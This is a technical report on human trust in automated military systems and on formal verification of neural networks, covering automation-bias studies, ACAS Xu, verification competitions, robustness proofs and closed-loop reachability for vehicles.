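The board's remedy was to give operators more control. Hawley doubts that this is enough, because people are so poor at monitoring machines. In 2017 he wrote that crews in tests of Patriot software upgrades still had incidents like those of 2003, especially when events did not go as planned. In his experience, officials will say that humans are in control when there is little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, made much the same point about AI targeting to a congressional commission in September 2026: "The approval button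 alone does not demonstrate the control" (quoted in Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it, or to miss something because the machine did not point it out. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task. All the students had instruments that were always accurate, and some also had a computer aid that usually alerted them to events. When the aid failed to give an alert, the students who had it responded correctly to 59 per cent of events, compared with 97 per cent of the same events for those without it. The participants were students, so the gap may be different for pilots.

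The problem seems to grow as machines do more. *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lyons, Clark et al., 2017) cites a meta-analysis in which performance fell most after a failure when the automation had been carrying out actions itself.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries the aircraft-identification task that the West Point cadets later did. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. People who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. If that holds for soldiers, a one-day introduction to a new system could leave them more likely to misuse it than no introduction. But the study compared people who already knew different amounts about AI and did not train anyone, and those who know a lot may differ in other ways too.

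Experiments on a screen may also underestimate how far people will follow a machine in real danger. In one virtual-building study that Lyons and colleagues describe, a robot led people to a meeting room before an emergency. People tended not to follow it to the exit if it had lost its way earlier. *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette and colleagues, 2016) reports a similar experiment in a real building, with smoke and an alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot, although half had watched it navigate badly a few minutes before.

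### How F-16 pilots came to trust a system that takes the controls

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes control of an F-16 and pulls it up when the jet is about to hit the ground. Pilots have reason to dislike this, since a false activation at low level or in a dogfight could be dangerous.

For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017), Ho and colleagues interviewed F-16 pilots during the automatic ground collision avoidance system's first year in the field. Most had accepted the system, and their trust grew as they heard of pilots it had saved. They remained somewhat sceptical and tended to blame faults on the hardware. They also said that an activation did not harm a pilot's reputation, which the researchers had not expected. An earlier survey of 142 fighter pilots, *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology* (2016), linked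 trust to the pilots' dispositions, what they had learned about the system and the situations they flew in.

The researchers judged the pilots' trust to be broadly appropriate, which is plausible because the system has one narrow job and a save is hard to dispute. But the evidence is mostly what pilots said about themselves. Interviews also raised the possibility that a display cue warning that the system is about to act could change how pilots fly. Researchers would have to compare flight records to find out whether the cue leads pilots to take more risks.

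### How to measure trust

Testers most often measure trust with a questionnaire. Razin and Alexander distinguish questionnaires that cover only whether someone trusts a system from longer ones that also cover why. Short questionnaires suit a pause during a task, while long ones give more detail but tire people out. Testers can also observe operators' behavior, such as how often they follow the machine's advice or take over from it. Some record physical signs such as heart rate. Razin and Alexander recommend combining methods because a questionnaire captures only what people are aware of.

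Measures of trust can disagree because people rely on machines for reasons other than trust. An overloaded operator may accept every recommendation because there is no time to check them. Under stress, people may follow a robot that they say they distrust. A takeover doesn't necessarily show distrust either, since a soldier may take over an autonomous truck at roadworks only because the rules require it.

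Even an accurate count of reliance doesn't show whether trust is calibrated. Suppose three soldiers each rely on the fence detector for half their images. The first relies on it only by day and is right 90 per cent of the time. The second chooses when to rely on it at random and is right 83.75 per cent of the time, and the third relies on it only at dusk and is right 77.5 per cent of the time. Testers need to record when each soldier relied on the detector and whether it was right.

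The Pentagon set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) in 2023 to develop methods for this kind of work. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an Army laboratory's part of the work, on armed drones and four-legged robots. Researchers collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, which ranged from a tabletop wargame and a virtual battlefield to live firing. They spent a month with one group before, during and after its training on the new equipment, and attached cameras and audio recorders to soldiers' kit.

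Mezzacappa and colleagues also wrote their own questionnaire, because existing ones came mostly from civilians or from young personnel with little field experience. In it, soldiers chose, for example, between an AI and a "battle buddy" for tasks such as covering fire. The researchers then checked statistically which questions people answered alike. The answers fell into four groups that did not fit together as a measure of trust should, and some questions covered two things at once. The researchers concluded that this version might not be a clear measure of trust, and planned to revise it.

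In the live firing, the researchers had assigned soldiers to drones that performed well or badly, but the exercise ended when all three drones broke. The robot also malfunctioned, after only four of six soldiers had completed a round of practice. Field trials like these are more realistic than laboratory experiments, but researchers have less control over what soldiers experience.

### Does transparency build trust?

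Lyons and colleagues argue that designers can help people trust a system appropriately by making it transparent. They say the system should convey its purpose, its progress on the task, what it has detected in its surroundings and who is responsible for what, as well as how it reaches decisions. A satellite navigation device does some of this when it reports that it has lost its signal.

Tate denies that trust can be built into a system and argues that an explanation that helps an operator may be useless to a regulator. On this view, transparency is valuable when it improves how someone relies on the system or supports a specific claim about it, but it does not automatically affect trust.

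The experiments mostly support Tate. Lyons and colleagues cite *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003) as evidence that information about how a system works helps people judge it. In that study, people who saw an aid make mistakes came to distrust it even when it was reliable, unless they had learned why it might err. The explanation reduced disuse but also increased unwarranted reliance, so it raised trust without always matching it to the aid's reliability.

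After a virtual robot lost its way while guiding people to an exit, an apology or explanation restored their trust if it came just before they had to decide whether to follow the robot, but had no effect if it came straight after the mistake. The robot was no better at finding exits in either case. Razin and Alexander add that explanations can increase an operator's workload, and that having one may reassure people who never examine it.

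Still, the two positions overlap. Lyons and colleagues also warn about overload, and they want operators to train with a system in many situations, including ones where it fails. Such training gives people the trial and error that Tate says they need. For the fence detector, a notice saying "less reliable at dusk" would be a sensible start. Testers could then give some soldiers the notice, others a week of practice with dusk images, and others both, and see which group stops relying on the detector at dusk.

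## What can formal verification prove about a neural network?

A fence detector that classifies a thousand dusk images correctly could still misclassify the next one. Formal verification can rule out mistakes for every input in a defined set, including inputs nobody has tested, because it analyses the network's arithmetic instead of sampling its behaviour. But someone must define the set of inputs and the required output exactly, and a computer must be able to complete the proof.

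### Proofs and counterexamples

A verification query consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs and a property that the outputs should have. A verifier is a program that tries either to prove that every input in the set gives an output with the property or to find a counterexample, an input whose output lacks it. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A proof is harder to check because it covers every input in the set, and there may be infinitely many.

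A verifier is sound if its answers are always right, so that any property it reports as proved holds. It is complete if it settles every query, given enough time. A program that always answered "don't know" would be sound but useless. A program that tried a million random inputs and reported a proof whenever none of them failed would be unsound, because an input it hadn't tried might fail. Soundness matters more than completeness for safety, because a false proof may persuade engineers to stop looking for a fault, while an unfinished proof leaves them no worse off than before.

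### A network small enough to check by hand

Most networks that verifiers handle contain nodes called rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). It is "on" when its input is positive and "off" when its input is negative.

Take a network with one input x, which lies between −1 and 1, and two ReLUs whose outputs add up to y:

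y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose the property is that y never exceeds 1.5. It holds because y is the absolute value of x and so is never more than 1. A verifier has to prove this from the network's arithmetic.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, carries ranges through the network. If x is between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is between 0 and 1, and so is ReLU(−x). Their sum is therefore between 0 and 2. This doesn't prove the property, since 2 is more than 1.5, but it doesn't refute it either. y could reach 2 only if x were both 1 and −1. Interval arithmetic computes each node's range separately, so it doesn't account for both nodes receiving the same x.

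Splitting the inputs at x = 0 solves the problem:

| Range of x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | Range found for y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |

In each half, y is at most 1, and the two halves together cover every allowed input. The property is therefore true.

Bound propagation carries ranges or other limits through a network. Branch and bound combines it with splitting. The verifier computes bounds, sets aside any part of the problem where they are good enough, splits the rest and repeats the process.

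A verifier needs fewer splits if it tightens its bounds, which it can do by using straight lines that depend on x instead of plain ranges. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. These limits add up to exactly 1 because x cancels out, so the verifier proves the property without splitting. In a larger network, the gaps between the lines and the true values build up from layer to layer, and splitting becomes necessary again. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verifiers combine linear bounds with branch and bound and run on graphics processors.

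### Why the number of splits can explode

A verifier can split the inputs, as above, or it can split a node by treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. Once it has fixed the state of every ReLU, only linear arithmetic remains, which computers handle well. But a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. Ten ReLUs give 1,024 combinations, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Splitting inputs also leads to exponential growth. Halving the range of each of five inputs produces 32 pieces, but doing the same for a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 inputs, would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces.

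In practice, a verifier can often avoid most of these cases because one split may fix the state of many nodes. In the tiny network, splitting at x = 0 fixed both ReLUs.

No known method avoids the explosion for every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that a counterexample can be checked quickly (in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size), but a method that always settled the query quickly would also quickly solve a large family of famously hard problems.

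The argument turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate this clause:

1 − ReLU(1 − (A + B + (1 − C)))

The result is 1 if at least one part of the clause is true and 0 otherwise. If the network adds the results for n clauses, the total can reach n only if some choice satisfies every clause. A verifier that can determine whether the total ever reaches n can therefore solve the puzzle.

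The construction must also restrict every input to 0 or 1, but the expression in the published argument also allows 0.5. Requiring A − ReLU(2A − 1) to equal zero, and the same for the other inputs, fixes the error, so the conclusion still holds. However, it concerns the worst case, and networks trained for real tasks may be much easier to verify.

### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

The best-known test of verification on a realistic system involved ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers stored its decisions in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. They then trained 45 small networks as a possible replacement, which together needed less than three megabytes.

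Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. It scores five advisories ("clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn), and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. The developers made 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

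Earlier versions of the certification work relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues argued that these could not show that the networks were free of faults, because the networks also respond to all the situations between the simulated ones. They wrote a verifier, Reluplex, that extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex temporarily allows a ReLU's input and output to violate the ReLU function, then repairs them. It splits a node into its active and inactive cases only if repeated repairs fail.

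For example, suppose the query about the tiny network is whether some x between 0 and 1 makes y at least 0.5. Reluplex starts with every value at zero, which makes y too low, so it sets y to 0.5. Now ReLU(x) has to output 0.5, but its input is still zero. Reluplex raises that input to 0.5, which makes x equal to 0.5. The other node then receives −0.5 and outputs zero, so all the constraints hold and Reluplex has found a suitable x without splitting.

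Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. The times are totals for all the networks on which they tested each one:

| Property | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays under a set limit | Proved for 41 networks, timed out for 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 |
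| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower: never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | Proved for 1 | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | Proved for 1 | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Timed out for 1 | – |
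| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Violated by 1 | 11 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | Proved for 1 | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | Proved for 1 | 5.5 |

The times add up to about ten days, which was good for 2017, since earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with only 10 to 20 hidden nodes. Splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle all the others. Property 1 needed about 37,000 splits per network on average, a large number but far smaller than 2³⁰⁰.

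The two kinds of violation had different causes. For property 8, Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. For property 2, the researchers decided the networks' behaviour was acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. A verifier can find that a network breaks a property, but people have to decide whether the network or the property is wrong.

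The proofs are also narrower than their short descriptions suggest. In property 3, "straight ahead" means between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and within about 3.4 degrees of the aircraft's heading, and both aircraft must be flying at more than 290 metres per second. The proof does not cover an intruder at 1,400 feet. It also does not show that the aircraft will miss the intruder, which depends on how both move after the advisory.

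The software also has a weakness. Reluplex is sound in theory, but the program used rounded arithmetic because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding error but acknowledged that monitoring did not guarantee soundness.

### What verifiers could do in 2026

Reluplex is now mainly of historical interest, although researchers still build on it. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), for example, presents a framework for convolutional networks, which are often used for images. The annual competition gives a better picture of current tools. In 2025, eight teams took part, and the main track had 16 sets of queries (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The 2026 competition had 13 verifiers and 24 sets in the main track.

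In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. They usually needed only a few seconds, thanks to both faster hardware and better methods. Property 1 holds for all 45 networks, including the four on which Reluplex had run out of time. Property 7, which Reluplex also left open, is false, and the winning verifier found a counterexample in less than a second.

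That verifier, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, or 94 per cent. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. Its results varied widely between sets:

| Networks | Parameters in each | Time limit per query | Queries settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | about 70,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
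| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | up to 480 seconds | 36 of 45 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

A network's size is evidently a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its queries allowed changes to only a single pixel. The transformers are tiny, but their arithmetic is harder to bound. Several of the image sets leave out queries that simple methods could settle, so a verifier would probably do better on an unfiltered set. On the other hand, the teams could tune their tools for each set, and some of the networks had been trained specifically to make verification easier.

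The traffic-sign result is the most worrying for anyone who wants to use such networks on a road. Two of the three classifiers recognise over 95 per cent of German test signs, but the verifiers proved none of the 45 properties. In all 36 queries they settled, they found small changes to an image that changed the classifier's answer. The object-detection set is closer to the supply truck's task. Each query tests whether at least one of the detector's boxes still marks the same object after small changes to the image, and α,β-CROWN proved that this holds for 66 of 72. The detector is simplified and works on images of 52 by 52 pixels, much less detail than a truck's camera would provide.

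Vibecheck took second place, settling 3,108 queries with no recorded errors. Two people at Stony Brook University made it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. Writing a competitive verifier has evidently become much easier, which makes it more important to be able to check the answers verifiers give.

Checking verifiers' answers is still a weak point. Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The worst had 955 such answers, largely because of a late bug, while α,β-CROWN had one. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. They can test a counterexample by running the network, but they accept a reported proof unless another verifier finds a valid counterexample, so a false proof may go unnoticed.

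This makes it hard to interpret the result of a verifier called ACT, which reported proofs for all 200 of the transformer queries, while the next best verifier reported 123. The result may be a real advance. But ACT gave ten wrong answers on other sets, and the people who assembled the transformer queries had already removed those with counterexamples that an ordinary search could find. Any false proofs among the rest would therefore be difficult to detect.

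One remedy is to test verifiers on queries with known answers. The competition included 100 networks built from 3-SAT puzzles, half of them solvable, and four verifiers got all 100 right. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Even these proofs would leave a small gap, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while real networks compute with rounded numbers. If an output is extremely close to the limit, rounding can determine which side it falls on.

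### What a local robustness proof covers

Most of the image queries concern local robustness. A network is locally robust at an image if no change to that image within a stated limit alters the network's answer. The limit usually applies to each pixel value separately. With a limit of 2/255, for example, each red, green or blue value may rise or fall by up to 2 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

Such a proof covers far more images than anyone could test. A photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and each can take up to five whole-number settings within the limit. That gives up to 5³⁰⁷² images, a number with more than 2,000 digits, and most of them would look the same to a person.

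Suppose the truck's developer has a photograph of a mechanic standing beside a trailer, and a verifier proves that the network's answer, "person", is robust at that photograph. Slight camera noise cannot make the network miss the mechanic in that picture. But if the mechanic moves to the left or kneels down, or if it starts to rain, thousands of pixel values may change by far more than the two steps the proof allows, and the proof no longer applies. The developer could prove robustness at each new photograph, but the proofs would cover only small changes to the photographs in the collection.

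The proof also doesn't show that the label is correct. A network that labelled every image "person" would be perfectly robust. If the truck's network labels a kneeling mechanic as a tyre, a robustness proof at that image would show that it makes the same mistake on all nearly identical images.

Robustness can differ greatly even between inputs to the same network. Katz and colleagues examined five inputs to one ACAS Xu network. They found a counterexample for one input at a limit of 0.05, while another was robust at 0.1. Proofs took longer at larger limits. For this second input, the proof took six seconds at a limit of 0.01 and four hours at 0.1.

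Researchers therefore often report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier can prove it robust. In the 2026 competition report, one network trained to be easy to certify classified 83.5 per cent of 10,000 small photographs correctly. At a limit of 2/255, α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 66 per cent of the photographs and reached its time limit of 1,000 seconds per photograph on another 6.6 per cent. On the remaining 11 per cent or so that the network classified correctly, a tiny change could make it wrong. A similar network, trained for a limit of 8/255, classified only 57.2 per cent correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35.5 per cent, so robustness to larger changes can come with much lower ordinary accuracy.

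Certified accuracy gives some information about new images. If they resemble those in the test set, a similar share of the truck's correct answers should be robust. But this is a statistical estimate and, like the developer's detection rate, it would not predict performance at dusk or in rain if the test images came from dry afternoons. The truck also could not easily verify each image as it drove, because at 10 metres per second it would travel a kilometre during a single 100-second check.

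A more ambitious goal is global robustness, which requires that a small change to any input have only a small effect on the output. The definition has to use the network's scores instead of its final answers, because any network that gives more than one answer must switch between them somewhere, and inputs on either side of that boundary can be almost identical. Katz and colleagues expressed global robustness using two copies of the network side by side, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and could prove it only for small networks.

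Another approach is to define the set of images by physical changes. One competition set covers tiny movements of a camera indoors, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre, and the best verifiers proved 93 of its 100 properties. A truck's engine would probably shake its cameras much further than these movements. In another set, a second network generates slanted versions of handwritten digits, and several verifiers settled all 72 queries. Such a proof covers every image the second network can generate within the stated limits, but someone still has to check that those images resemble real slanted handwriting.

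Engineers could state useful properties for ACAS Xu because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. They can write "every intruder between 1,500 and 1,800 feet ahead" as a few inequalities. Nobody knows how to define "every image that contains a person" this way, and with such a definition the truck might not need a trained network to find people.

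## Why does a proof about the network not cover the whole vehicle?

Suppose someone did define "every image that contains a person", and a verifier proved that the supply truck's network answers correctly on all of them. The truck could still run over a mechanic if its brakes were worn or its software braked too late. A proof that the truck stops in time has to cover everything between the camera and the road, and each part adds an assumption.

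### From the camera to the brakes

Several times a second, the truck's camera takes a picture, the network estimates the distance to the nearest person, the software chooses how hard to brake, and the truck slows down. Its new position then changes the next picture, so engineers call the arrangement a closed loop. In the notation of *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025), one trip round the loop is

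s(t+1) = f(s(t), C(P(s(t))))

Here s is the state, such as the truck's distance and speed. The camera P turns the state into an image, the controller C turns the image into an action, and the physics f turns the action into the next state. Robustness proofs cover only the network inside C. A proof about the truck must also cover P and f, and it must hold on every pass through the loop.

| Part of the loop | What the proof assumes | How the assumption could fail |
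|---|---|---|
| Camera | Which images it can produce at each distance | Mud covers half the lens |
| Network | The verified version is the one in the truck | The developer retrained it last week |
| Braking software | It acts within a stated time | An overloaded computer responds late |
| Brakes and road | The truck slows at a stated minimum rate | The road is wet |
| Person | How fast and in which directions people move | A mechanic runs out from behind a trailer |

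If the truck slows at 5 metres per second squared (m/s²), it stops from 10 metres per second in 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres. If rain halves that deceleration, the truck needs 20 metres. A proof that assumes 5 m/s² is still mathematically valid, but it doesn't apply to the truck in the rain because that assumption is false.

### How a proof follows the vehicle through time

Closed-loop reachability means computing every state the system could be in after each step. If none of those states is unsafe, the system stays safe for the time covered. The exact set is usually too complicated to compute, so a verifier computes an over-approximation, a larger set guaranteed to contain it. As with the bounds on a single network, an unsafe state in the larger set may be a false alarm, because the system may never be able to reach it.

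Suppose the truck is creeping towards a loading dock. It starts between 8 and 12 metres away and covers half the remaining distance each second, so its first move is between 4 and 6 metres. A crude verifier subtracts one range from the other and gets a new distance of between 8 − 6 = 2 and 12 − 4 = 8 metres. It has combined the shortest distance with the longest move, although the truck makes its longest move only from the longest distance. The next step starts from this inflated range and inflates it further:

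| Time | True distance from dock | Distance the crude verifier computes |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 to 12 m | 8 to 12 m |
| 1 second | 4 to 6 m | 2 to 8 m |
| 2 seconds | 2 to 3 m | −2 to 7 m |

The true range shrinks, but the computed one grows until it includes a collision. Splitting the starting range into four one-metre pieces narrows the computed range at two seconds to between 1 and 4 metres, which rules the collision out. Another remedy, symbolic analysis, treats both steps as one formula in which the distance after two seconds is a quarter of the starting distance. This gives exactly 2 to 3 metres. A verifier can also work backwards from the collision to find which states lead to it.

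None of these remedies removes a real danger. If the network always overestimates the distance by one metre, a truck that starts 8 metres from the dock will be 3.5 metres away after one second, 1.25 after two and 0.125 after three, and will hit the dock during the fourth.

The same growth limits real tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding et al., 2026) describes a competition in which four tools tackled 12 closed-loop problems. The networks received the state directly, not through a camera. One tool, CORA, took 33 seconds to verify that a drone with 12 state variables reaches its target height within five seconds of flight. On a spacecraft-docking problem with only four state variables but a 40-second horizon, simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's computed set "explodes over time" and it reached no answer. CORA also verified a controller that balances a pole on a cart, but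 only after shrinking the range of each of the four starting values to 40 per cent of its original width, which left less than 3 per cent of the original set of starting states.

### Emergency braking from camera images

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reports the most advanced recent result with a camera in the loop. A simulated car must stop before reaching a stationary obstacle. The two state variables are distance (up to 60 metres) and speed (up to 30 metres per second). The controller receives the speed and a 32 by 32 pixel image 20 times a second, and the proof covers 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds.

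No formula describes a real camera, so the researchers replaced it with a small network that draws an image for any given state. They divided the starting states into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second, and examined every cell for collisions. An earlier team had already tried the greyscale version:

| Simulated camera and method | Proved safe | Collision found | Unresolved | Hours on graphics processors |
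|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale, new method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, new method | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

All but three of the unresolved colour cells were ones the researchers had not yet analysed.

Most of the collisions, which occurred in a third of the cells, were unavoidable. Full braking slows the simulated car at 7.93 m/s², so it needs 57 metres to stop from top speed, and no controller could prevent a collision from about 32 per cent of the starting states. The car also slows at 2.53 m/s² with the brakes off, much faster than a real car coasting, so it would stop in time from about 39 per cent of the starting states even if the controller never braked. The network's decisions determine whether the car collides in only the remaining 30 per cent or so.

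The guarantee also applies only to the simulated camera. The complete result is for the greyscale version, whose images scored 0.449 for structural similarity to frames from a driving simulator, where 1 means identical. The colour version's images scored 0.823. The colour version varied only the height of the sun, so the proof did not cover rain or mud, and neither version allowed for slopes or variation in the brakes. The researchers do not claim that the proof is immune to rounding errors.

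They also replaced the colour benchmark's original perception network with a type that is easier to verify. The replacement's distance estimates were wrong by 0.38 metres on average, compared with 0.17 metres for a network of the original type and size. A developer may have to choose between a more accurate network and one that a verifier can check.

### What the mathematics leaves open

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2020) point out in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* that checking a perception network in the classic sense requires a formal definition of every type of road user, which they call extremely difficult, if not impossible, to write. Developers use labelled pictures instead, but the labels only identify what counts as a person in the pictures collected.

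Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle first. A rule such as "stay at least two metres from any person" involves only distances, and engineers can use it to work out how accurate the network has to be. This helps, but a verifier still needs to know which images a camera could capture of a real person. Akinwande and colleagues did not need to define an obstacle because their simulated camera drew it, so their proof covers only obstacles that look like the ones the camera draws.

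Written standards don't fill the gap either. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) found in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* that nobody could yet turn such standards into formal specifications for checking tools.

The model of the vehicle's surroundings may also be wrong. Seshia and colleagues note that designers may be unable to list everything that matters on a road. To be cautious, designers could let the mechanics in the model move in any direction at any speed, but the verifier would then report collisions that could never happen, and the truck would pass only if it were parked. If they limit the mechanics to walking pace, the proof won't cover a mechanic who runs.

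An adversary can exploit a rule that a network has been proved to follow. *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018) warns that illusions of nearby objects could repeatedly trigger an unmanned aircraft's collision avoidance. Someone could likewise use a figure painted on a board to keep the supply truck from making its delivery, because the truck would follow its proved rule to stop for anything that looks like a person.

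A guarantee proved about a model applies to a real machine only if the proof's assumptions hold there, and an engineer can't check an assumption that nobody wrote down. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on cyber-physical systems. They found that assumptions about sensing and perception were often underspecified, and that assumptions about neural networks were rarely stated. They chose the papers partly for variety, so the counts do not measure the whole field.

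The deployed system can also differ from the verified one in its timing and implementation. In the 2026 closed-loop competition, one tool analysed every controller as if it reacted continuously, although the cruise-control network, for example, acts only every tenth of a second. The supply truck travels a metre in that time. Its onboard computer may also round numbers differently from the verifier, or drop a camera frame when busy.

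Retraining creates another gap. Haugh and colleagues note that any change to a formally verified system risks invalidating the proof. If the developer adds pictures of kneeling mechanics and retrains the network, the old proof no longer applies, even though the truck is safer. Repeating a proof the size of the greyscale one would take a single graphics processor about six weeks. If the truck kept learning on the road, verification at design time would probably be insufficient, according to *Assured Autonomy* (2020).

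But this is a weak reason to prefer testing, because old test results may not hold for a changed network either. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues argue in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) that a purely statistical approach requires complete recertification after even a slight modification.

### Which assumptions have researchers eased?

Fulton and colleagues identified three assumptions behind existing proofs about cyber-physical systems:

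1. The system already has a symbolic description of the world, such as the position of every relevant obstacle, at least within some margin of error.
2. The designers have a complete model of how the vehicle and everyone around it choose their actions.
3. The designers know the laws of motion well enough to predict how each action affects safety.

The emergency-braking proof starts from images, which reduces the need for known positions, but it assumes a model of the camera. Researchers have made less progress in accounting for other people's decisions. The obstacle in that study never moves, and the car ahead in the cruise-control problem brakes in one scripted way.

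For motion, Fulton and colleagues proposed software that detects when its predictions fail, builds a better model and derives new safety rules from it. When they tested it in the video game *Road Runner*, it learned far better restrictions on its actions than designers had supplied. This is encouraging, but the game's physics is much simpler than that of a loaded truck on gravel.

Seshia and colleagues set out five broader challenges, and progress on them has been uneven:

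| Challenge | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Modelling the surroundings, including people | Mostly open; proofs use simple, scripted scenes |
| Writing a formal specification | Feasible for distances and speeds, open for "a person" |
| Modelling systems that learn | Eased for frozen networks, open for those that keep learning |
| Making tools fast enough | Much eased; verifiers can settle some questions about networks with over 100 million parameters |
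| Designing systems to be correct from the start | Partly eased by training networks for easier verification |

Training a controller to be robust can make it much faster to verify. In the 2026 competition, CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller that steers a robot around an obstacle, but only 2.3 seconds for one trained to be robust.

### Ways to narrow the gap

Engineers can avoid much of the difficulty by proving the safety of a conventional controller and letting it overrule the network. Fulton and colleagues illustrate this with a car approaching a stop sign. The car may brake at any time, but it may accelerate only if

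2bd ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv)

where d is the distance to the sign, v the speed, b the braking rate, A the maximum acceleration and ε the longest time between decisions. The condition ensures that the car could accelerate until its next decision and still stop in time. If the supply truck is travelling at 10 metres per second, with b = 5, A = 1 and ε = 0.1, the right-hand side is 112.06. Dividing by 2b gives 11.2 metres, the 10 metres it needs to stop plus an allowance for the delay.

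A proof of this rule covers every speed and distance from which the vehicle can still stop, for any length of drive, and does not require analysing a network. Researchers have used similar methods on train control and aircraft collision avoidance. But the rule assumes that its values for d and b are correct. If rain cuts the vehicle's braking to 2.5 m/s² and it starts to brake 11.2 m from the line, it will cross the line at 6.6 m/s.

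Suppose a contract between components requires that the network never overestimate a distance by more than half a metre. The braking software can then require a measured distance of 11.7 metres, and engineers can prove that it is safe whenever the network meets the contract. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) presents a way to derive such contracts automatically, each requiring as little of the network as safety allows. It also concludes that proving the network meets the contract is infeasible, because the network is too complex and the sensor and surroundings are too hard to model. It proposes monitoring the network's outputs in operation instead. The contract still gives testers a definite quantity to measure, which in this example is how far the network overestimates distance.

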